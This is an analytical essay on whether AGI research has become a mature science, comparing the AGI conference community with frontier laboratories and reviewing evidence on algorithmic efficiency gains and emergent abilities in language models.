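Watson was IBM's quiz-playing system, and NARS is Wang's own reasoning system. Wang points out that the best way to achieve one of these aims is usually a poor way to achieve the others. A more realistic model of a layer of neurons is progress towards simulating a brain, but it may be of no use in designing an ideally rational agent. This limits how much the schools can build on each other's results, even when they are on good terms.

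Kuhn noticed that scientists without a paradigm tend to write books, because they must justify their subject from its foundations. Once they share a paradigm, they can write short papers for colleagues who already accept those foundations. The AGI community publishes many short papers, but Wang's list of its important works includes many books that present a whole system or theory: Laird's on Soar, Bach's on motivated cognition, Wang's on his own logic, and two volumes by Goertzel and colleagues. Even the short papers can be ambitious, such as "Structural Emergence in Partially Ordered Sets is the Key to Intelligence" from 2011.

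Researchers were still debating the foundations in 2013. One workshop that year was about whether probability theory is the right way to handle uncertainty, and another was about formal foundations for AGI. Kühnberger and colleagues comment that if the field needs a new research paradigm, it will need a thorough formal basis. They also report that speakers in the session on learning proposed new approaches instead of presenting detailed results about popular methods. Those approaches may have been good, but a field isn't accumulating results if each speaker brings a new one.

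The conference helped by holding all its talks in a single track, unusually, so that people would hear about methods far from their own. That policy is sensible for a divided field, although it would be impractical in a mature science with thousands of specialists.

The community hasn't agreed on a measure of success either. Recognising human-level AGI has proved difficult, though Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field suggested it might be relatively straightforward, for example with the Turing test or a robot that graduates from university. Some people now claim that machines have passed the Turing test, and Wang regards any announcement that AGI has arrived as a personal opinion, since there is no consensus on how to measure it. When the AGI Society assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model with a range of tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, rather than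 one agreed standard.

The AGI Society promised "every major school of thought, in one room" at its 2026 conference (*AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference*, 2026). It planned sessions on combining neural networks with symbols, on practical "proto-AGI" systems, and on predictive coding and active inference, two theories from neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. If nobody knows which approach will work, it is useful for supporters of each to hear from the others. But this variety also means that the field was still divided into schools 15 years after people noticed a mood of normal science.

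### When mainstream AI claimed to be a science

Norvig and Stuart Russell had already claimed in their textbook that mainstream AI had matured. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson quote the 2010 edition in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* In Russell and Norvig's view, AI had adopted the scientific method, and researchers now usually built on existing theories instead of proposing new ones, based their claims on theorems or experiments instead of intuition, and worked on real applications instead of toy examples.

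The textbook passage, reproduced on a blog as *AI adopts the scientific method (1987–present)* (2020), also draws on a 1998 article by David McAllester. He wrote that early AI researchers cut themselves off from the rest of computer science because they thought new kinds of symbolic computation had made much of classical theory obsolete. By 1998, he wrote, researchers were abandoning this isolation and using information theory, statistical modelling and control theory.

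In 2014 Wang and colleagues agreed that AI had changed in this way, but they thought researchers had made the field manageable by giving up on its original goal of general intelligence and treating each problem as a search for a fixed algorithm, a procedure that always turns a given input into the right output in the same way. People, by contrast, may handle the same problem differently on two occasions, depending on the situation and on what they have learned in between. Wang and colleagues therefore called for a "paradigm shift" towards systems that combine many small steps as they go along.

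Wang and colleagues were partly right. A reasoning model does combine small steps as it works, and it may take a different route each time it gets the same problem. But the laboratories built it with ordinary learning algorithms, so this flexibility didn't require a break with computer science. Wang and colleagues also wanted a system's methods to depend on its whole past experience. A model with frozen parameters doesn't meet that requirement, and this complaint resembles the current one about continual learning.

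Good scientific habits also didn't prevent upheaval in mainstream AI. In 2010, computer vision researchers used shared image datasets and compared their methods carefully. Within a few years, neural networks had replaced most of those methods.

Shared tests helped make the change so quick. In the 2012 image-recognition contest, the winning network had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the best competing method. Researchers who had spent years on other approaches could see at once how far behind they were. The AGI conference community had no test that could have settled a dispute between, say, Soar and AIXI in this way.

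### The gains came from elsewhere

The AGI conference community did not develop the 2012 network, the transformer or the GPT models. This is the strongest evidence against its claim to maturity, because a field that is building up knowledge about general intelligence ought to produce some of the most general systems.

But deep learning was already known there. In 2011, a year before the famous contest, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Dan Cireșan and colleagues presented "On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision". Schmidhuber was an author of six of the accepted papers.

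Many people also moved from the community to the laboratories. Shane Legg, who had studied under AIXI's inventor Marcus Hutter, co-founded DeepMind. Three other authors from the 2011 conference, Tom Schaul, Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau, later worked there.

The AGI community had a winning approach on its programme, a fast network for recognising images, but no shared test to help recognise it. The network looked like one of about fifty proposals, alongside papers on the geometry of mind and the illusion of internal joy.

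The community's defenders can reasonably point to differences in funding, since a group of ten people can't train a frontier language model. A Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of AGI projects (2020) found that the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four largest, and the other two were brain-research projects in Lausanne.

Cost only partly explains why most of the conference community didn't pursue deep learning. Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network on two gaming graphics cards, at a time when a small group with the right idea could still beat everyone else. Most of the community had already chosen other approaches by the time deep learning became too expensive for small groups.

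### Goertzel's reply: Hyperon

Goertzel disputes that the laboratories have won. In the AGI Society's announcement of the 2026 conference, he says that serious AGI researchers understand that scaling language models won't produce full human-level AGI. He thinks that reaching it will take further research advances, but that major breakthroughs may come soon. This is compatible with his prediction of steady progress in 2026, because that prediction was mostly about useful products.

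His own alternative is Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Its central part, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a metagraph. In an ordinary graph, links connect nodes. For example, a link might connect Ana to Ben to record that she is his parent. In a metagraph, a link can also connect to another link, so the system can record that Carl doubts that Ana is Ben's parent by linking Carl to the first link.

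Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, works directly on this store. Suppose the Atomspace also records that Ben is Dina's parent. A MeTTa program can then do the following:

1. It searches for any three people *x*, *y* and *z* such that *x* is a parent of *y*, and *y* is a parent of *z*.
2. It finds Ana, Ben and Dina.
3. It adds a link recording that Ana is Dina's grandparent.

The program is itself a piece of metagraph, so another program can find, examine and rewrite it. Goertzel hopes that logical reasoning, neural networks and other methods will share one Atomspace, so that one can be used where another fails. For example, a neural network might pick out links worth considering, and a reasoning program might check whether they are consistent.

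This work builds on earlier systems from Goertzel's own school. Hyperon's Atomspace comes from OpenCog and, before that, the Novamente Cognition Engine. Linas Vepstas designed OpenCog's search program, which gradually became able to transform knowledge as well as find it, and MeTTa turned this into a full language.

It is much less clear that the design will produce general intelligence. The example above is easy because somebody has already decided what counts as a parent and entered the facts. Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* largely describes systems that worked well with knowledge people had prepared in this way, but were later outperformed by methods that learned from raw data. Hyperon could avoid this if its programs learned most of their own knowledge, but the ability to store and rewrite knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will.

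In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, Goertzel predicts that AGI will arrive in 2029. They also discuss OmegaClaw. Its core code is public, so outsiders can test the software, which they can't do with most frontier models.

A good test would be to give a Hyperon system and a language model the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same budget. If Hyperon kept learning and the language model didn't, people outside Goertzel's school would have a reason to adopt his methods. An elegant design is a much weaker reason, because most rival schools have one too.

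### Whether the laboratories are now the mature field

Researchers at the frontier laboratories look much more like Kuhn's normal scientists. Wang lists ACT-R, AIXI, Cyc and others separately among his representative AGI projects, but uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models because they are so similar at that level of description. An engineer who moves from one of these laboratories to another can start with the methods she already knows, while someone who moved from ACT-R to AIXI would have to learn a new subject.

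The laboratories also build on one another's results, even when they try to keep them secret. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 without publishing the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek couldn't copy a method that OpenAI hadn't described, so this was a kind of independent replication, which was possible because both companies already used most of the same techniques.

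Replication of this kind shows that a general method works, but outsiders still can't check particular claims. Wang says he chose projects with ample publications on their technical details. One of the two publications he cites for ChatGPT is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which omits the model's size, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI said it left these out for competitive and safety reasons. In 2020 it had published GPT-3's size and much about its data, so it had become more secretive as its models became more important.

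Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the Chinchilla formula only because a chart of the results was public. A similar error in a laboratory's private curves could mislead people for years.

Some laboratories are more open. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo language models with their training data and code, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training. However, these models are smaller and weaker than the best commercial ones, so researchers can't assume that findings from them also hold for frontier models.

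The rapid turnover of tests is another possible sign of immaturity. Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in 2018, and models passed its human baseline within about a year. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, in under two years. ARC-AGI is already in its third version.

Retiring a test is a sign of progress if models have mastered it, but a bad sign if scores rose because the questions had leaked into the training data, or if better scores didn't mean better performance on anything else. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, because they don't know what a laboratory trained its model on.

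GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with and without the adapter, and both scores may be accurate. The more basic problem is that people disagree about whether the test should measure the model alone or together with software that helps it, so they also disagree about what the laboratories have achieved.

Secrecy by itself doesn't make a technology immature. Chipmakers guard their manufacturing methods, and few people would call chipmaking immature. But a chipmaker's customers can measure the finished chip's speed and power consumption. An AI laboratory's customers can easily measure a model's price and speed, but not its general intelligence, so they have to rely much more on tests whose meaning is in dispute.

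### A separate verdict for each group

On most of the four signs of maturity, the laboratories do better than the conference community.

| Sign | Conference community | Frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problems and measures | No, though some schools have their own | Yes for predicting text and many specific tasks, no for AGI |
| Results that build on one another | Mostly within schools | Yes, although outsiders can't check many of them |
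| Theory that predicts | Exact mathematics for ideal agents, but few predictions about real systems | Scaling laws predict loss, but not which abilities will appear |
| Working links to other sciences | Many shared ideas, fewer shared results | Strong links to computing, looser ones to neuroscience |

By Kuhn's standards, the conference community as a whole lacks the kind of paradigm that makes a science mature. It has competing schools, each with its own foundations, and Wang still thought so in February 2026. Some parts of the community are more mature. The researchers behind the Common Model of Cognition, for example, share a framework and are extending it. Their small number doesn't rule them out, because a community in Kuhn's sense can be very small.

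The laboratories have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Their engineers share a design, a training recipe and a sense of which problems are worth solving, and much of their work is what Kuhn called puzzle-solving. Critics who compare deep learning to alchemy fairly complain that the science can't explain why it works, but the engineering can still build on earlier results.

However, this is a paradigm for training large neural networks, and the laboratories are mature only in that respect. Nobody has shown that it is also a paradigm for building AGI. A research community can solve its chosen puzzles very well while neglecting a problem its methods don't fit, and long-term learning may be one such problem.

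Goertzel's 2011 remark was therefore premature if he meant normal science in Kuhn's sense, but right, and early, if he meant respectability. In July 2026, he said that the push towards AGI was "emerging from the niche research world", when The AI Collective, a network of more than 250,000 people who build and use AI, became a partner of the AGI Conference (The AI Collective, 2026). According to the conference, more than 500 people now attend each year, in person or online. However, most of the money and staff have gone to laboratories with a different approach, and the community has yet to agree on an alternative.

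## Whether past gains came from a few large ideas or many small ones

Engineers at frontier labs spend much of their time on small improvements to shared methods. If such improvements account for most of the progress since 2012, they set a good precedent for reaching AGI the same way. But if most of it came from one or two rare ideas, the next stage may not come until someone has another. Researchers have tried to settle this by measuring how much compute each new method saves.

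### Separating better methods from more compute

Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss with its old method and 25 with a new one. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the gain is the same at every scale, a lab that uses 100 units with the new method will do as well as one that uses 400 with the old.

The simplest way to track such gains is to pick a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over the years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, a network could match the 2012 contest winner with 44 times less compute.

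The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months.

Comparing only two models can give a very misleading estimate of the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

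### Halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to study many systems at once. It collected results for more than 400 language models, about 231 of which came with enough information to use. The models dated from 2012 to 2023 and had scores for predicting text from either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection.

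The researchers started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from a model's parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. They replaced *N* with an effective number of parameters that grows every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and *g* is the rate at which better methods make each parameter more useful. They treated training tokens the same way, with a separate rate. They compared about 90 versions of the model on results held back from the fitting and chose one that predicted well and was easy to interpret.

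In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval corresponds to a saving of anywhere from about 190-fold to about 17 million-fold. The most quoted figure from the paper, a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a saving that large in their data.

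Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. A Shapley analysis, which averages the effect of adding each factor over every possible order, attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to better methods. The order matters because a better method may help a large model more than a small one.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, or about a fifth of the total gain from better methods. By these estimates, the transformer made the largest known contribution, but most of the gain came from other improvements.

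Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a serious weakness in this approach. The formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods in a given year. If laboratories with better methods also choose different amounts of compute, the fit can't properly separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. Ho now calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal, because correcting for it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

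Later estimates are mostly higher, but no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from different tests on one scale. Its main method gives a saving of about 6 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Ho's best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other later training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar.

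### Testing the small ideas one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold figure. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Alternative | Compute saving |
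|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each block | GeLU, an older function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of rescaling | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09× |
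| Different schedules for shrinking the step size | One another | Under 1.05× |

These savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style transformer by reversing four of the improvements together. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. (A calculation based on individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.)

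They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the car it was made for, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network transformers replaced. Gundlach and colleagues also included generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network. The total came to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

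### One change that mattered more with scale

The researchers next trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. After they subtracted an estimated loss floor of 1.9, the loss fell with compute as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, C^−0.089 for the early-style transformer, and C^−0.093 for the modern transformer. The later improvements to the transformer therefore hardly changed the exponent.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get better, because their curves of loss against compute have different slopes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

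Gundlach and colleagues say this is slightly more than Ho's estimate of 60, but Ho's own figure is 7.2. They may be thinking of a figure Ho quotes from Hernandez and Brown, who found a 61-fold saving on a translation task.

The benefit of Chinchilla's correction to earlier advice about model size also depends on scale. The older advice was only slightly worse at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the gap is wider for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all their estimates to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the 2023 value on the trend for notable models.

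| Change | Compute saving at 2023 scale | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because savings multiply, so a fourfold saving counts twice as much as a twofold one. The third row includes a twofold saving for mixture-of-experts designs, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for all the other improvements.

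Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a few architectural changes produced most of the gain, with long periods of small refinements in between. This is the best direct evidence that past progress depended on large ideas, but the exact figures are uncertain. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure requires an extrapolation of at least five orders of magnitude. When the researchers held the losses measured at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

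Their first version gave a total of 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. The revision halved the total, but the share due to scale-dependent changes only fell from 89% to 88%, so the share seems much more reliable than the total. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in calling the evidence conclusive, because few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope.

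Gundlach and colleagues also understate the gap between their estimate and Ho's. They put it at 6.5-fold, but their 3,360-fold saving covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho's 22,000-fold saving covers only 2014 to 2023. If Ho's central rate had held from 2012, the saving would have been about 54,000-fold and the gap about 16-fold. Untested ideas or better data could therefore explain more of the gain than the 6.5-fold gap suggests.

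### How one idea can look like steady progress

A made-up example shows why Ho and Gundlach can disagree so much about the transformer. Suppose an old method and a new one have the same reducible loss (the part above the floor) at some amount of compute, C₀. As compute grows, this loss falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and as C^−0.06 with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that were further apart than these.

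After a millionfold increase in compute, the old method has 50% of its original reducible loss left and the new one has 44%. That may not seem like much, but the old method would need another 16-fold increase to catch up. In general, if the new method uses compute C, the old one needs (C/C₀)^0.2 times as much. (Starting from the old method's budget gives a smaller number. If that budget has grown a millionfold, the new method needs 10 times less.)

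Now suppose that laboratories adopt the new method in year 0, have no further ideas, and use four times as much compute each year.

| Years since the switch | Compute compared with year 0 | Saving over the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 16× | 1.7× |
| 4 | 256× | 3.0× |
| 6 | About 4,100× | 5.3× |
| 8 | About 66,000× | 9.2× |
| 10 | About 1 million× | 16× |

The saving grows by 32% every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and it would reach 100-fold after a ten-billionfold increase in compute. Researchers made no discoveries after year 0, but someone looking at the chart would naturally assume they had been making small ones steadily.

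There was no progress relative to the new method. Gundlach and colleagues found the same thing with increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Ho's formula can't properly represent an advantage that grows with scale. In the formula, the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so the estimated saving barely changes with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10^22 operations to 7.2-fold at 10^25. Any further advantage that transformers gained as they grew would tend to look like general yearly progress. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with exponents that changed over time. These fitted almost as well as the version they chose, so their data can't rule out either account.

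A smooth trend in efficiency is therefore poor evidence that the gains came from many small ideas. It is also less reliable for forecasting, because this kind of gain stops growing when compute stops growing.

### Better data, trade secrets and the case for small ideas

Ho has accepted much of this. He thinks a few scale-dependent changes probably explain a large part of the measured gains, but he doubts they explain all of them. In the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

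In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, whose training included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but nobody tests models on those. On this view, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better-chosen training data.

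In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

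These results support the case for small ideas, because better data comes from many separate improvements in collecting and filtering text. However, the experiment began after the switch to transformers, and the models were tiny. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

Their more important point is that many improvements to the recipes since 2019 save little compute but stop a large training run from failing, for example by keeping the numbers in the network from growing out of control. A trick that saves only 5% in a small experiment may be indispensable for training a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses this kind of value.

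Company insiders also report a steady supply of improvements. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that laboratories frequently find ways to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. One tenfold reduction equals nearly thirteen 1.2-fold reductions multiplied together. Whether large or small ideas contribute more therefore depends on how many small ones there are for each large one, which he doesn't specify.

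Amodei guessed that the total gain was about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that he is probably counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connection problems cut the share of their power it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. This is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% shouldn't count it again.

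The same essay estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay tentatively attributes this 600-fold fall over seven years to cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). The division is guesswork, but it shows that several smaller improvements could explain a fall of that size without any single large idea.

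Private methods are harder to assess. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, and that shared improvements reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold. The compute that different developers needed to reach the same capability varied by up to 61-fold. Ideas that outsiders have never seen could explain much of that variation, but a 61-fold advantage could come from one large idea or dozens of small ones.

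Other follow-up work suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. One found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20. If the calculation above used 7 instead of 2, scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of the total gain, but the transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 63%. So a gain can depend almost entirely on scale and still come from several ideas.

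### The parts of the transformer

The 72% share treats the transformer as one idea, but its inventors assembled it largely from parts that other people had already published.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in 2014. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. With attention, the network computes how much weight to give each word of the original sentence before it produces each new word. The rest of their network still processed words one at a time.

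In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft used residual connections to train image networks with up to 152 layers. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction, and the training signal can travel back through many layers without fading. Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalisation in 2016, which rescales the numbers in a layer to keep them within a steady range.

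Even the transformer's idea of not processing text one word at a time had a precedent. In 2016, Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without word-by-word processing to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others the following year.

The eight researchers combined these parts, ran several attention calculations side by side, and added a signal to mark each word's position. They also removed the word-by-word processing that most language research then relied on, so training made much better use of chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

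The transformer combined existing ideas, but it was also a conceptual advance, because few people expected a network to handle language so well without processing the words in order. Having the ideas wasn't enough to produce it, since one of them, attention, had been public for nearly three years before the transformer appeared.

Gundlach and colleagues compared whole designs, so their experiment can't show which part made the slope steeper. It might have been attention alone, or attention together with the residual connections that make deep networks trainable. If several parts were necessary, the 352-fold saving came from a series of medium-sized ideas from different teams. Someone could test this by removing one part at a time and repeating the scaling experiment, instead of measuring the loss at a single size.

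### The parts of a reasoning model

Reasoning models have a similar history. In 1992 Ronald Williams published a basic method for training networks by reward. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve far more arithmetic word problems if the prompt contains worked solutions for them to imitate. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those.

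The main parts of o1's method had been public for at least two years when OpenAI released the model in 2024, but the company had still needed to make them work together at scale. DeepSeek's R1 later showed that the method could be fairly simple. In one experiment, DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning with automatic checks to raise a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

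Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times the pretraining compute. Forethought says training models to reason was probably the greatest single leap of the last few years. It also thinks the benefit depends on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and small models stop improving much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's efficiency gain grows with compute, but nobody has done the same for reasoning training.

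The worked solutions in Wei's prompts also barely helped small models, so someone who tried the idea on a model the size of GPT-2 would have had good reason to give up on it.

### Large and small steps in other technologies

In 2013, Katja Grace studied algorithmic progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion that improvements were mostly incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She estimated that gains from algorithms were about 50–100% as large as those from hardware, but considered this optimistic because people are more likely to measure progress where it is fast.

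Grace later co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. In 2020 it reported on nearly 40 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each produced, in one step, more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers chose trends in which they expected to find jumps, so such jumps are probably much rarer in technology as a whole.

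Some of the ten jumps depended on new science. The first nuclear weapons matched thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Others, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, depended more on a willingness to build on an unusual scale. AI Impacts counted jumps in performance, so it could miss an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew steadily over several years.

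The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the size of innovations on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which spread between competitors, so no AI project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make an enormous difference. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, but only humans have been to the moon. He thought a small team with the right insights could get far ahead of everyone else by building a system that improved itself.

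Hanson claimed that large innovations are rare enough for small ones to account for most progress. He later argued that AI is no exception, since citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every academic field. But citations are a poor measure of efficiency gains. A paper with a thousand times the usual number of citations may contain an idea that improves efficiency 2-fold or 352-fold.

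If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, progress in language models was more concentrated in large ideas than Hanson's account suggests. His prediction about the consequences was more accurate. Google published the transformer, its competitors adopted it, and only organisations that could pay for enormous training runs got the full benefit. A small team that kept the design secret in 2017 would have had a real advantage, but it could not have achieved most of the 352-fold saving.

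## Whether measured abilities rise smoothly or in jumps

People who forecast AI usually extend a trend line. This works if abilities grow gradually, but not if models suddenly gain abilities that slightly smaller models lack entirely. Sudden gains would also make it harder to tell whether a missing ability needs a new idea, because the next larger model might have it without one.

### Emergent abilities

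*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did far better.

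The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bears directly on whether AGI needs new concepts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters. One case doesn't show that scale will supply every missing ability, but it is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a model fails because of its design.

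In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is *p*^10.

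| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, the model gets three more tokens right and gains 11 points. Between the last two rows, it gets only 0.9 more tokens right and gains 55 points. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

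Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

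This explains much of the original evidence, but not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent. Multiple-choice exams are also harder to explain this way, because the model only has to pick one option. Accuracy could still appear to jump if the model's probability for the right option rose gradually until it overtook the others. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured that probability directly and found that it, too, only began to improve once the model's overall loss had fallen below a certain point.

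Chance also affects a model's measured abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer to random numbers and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. They did this 80 times with different random numbers. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups remained under a continuous measure. With a model three times the size, every copy did roughly as well as guessing or better.

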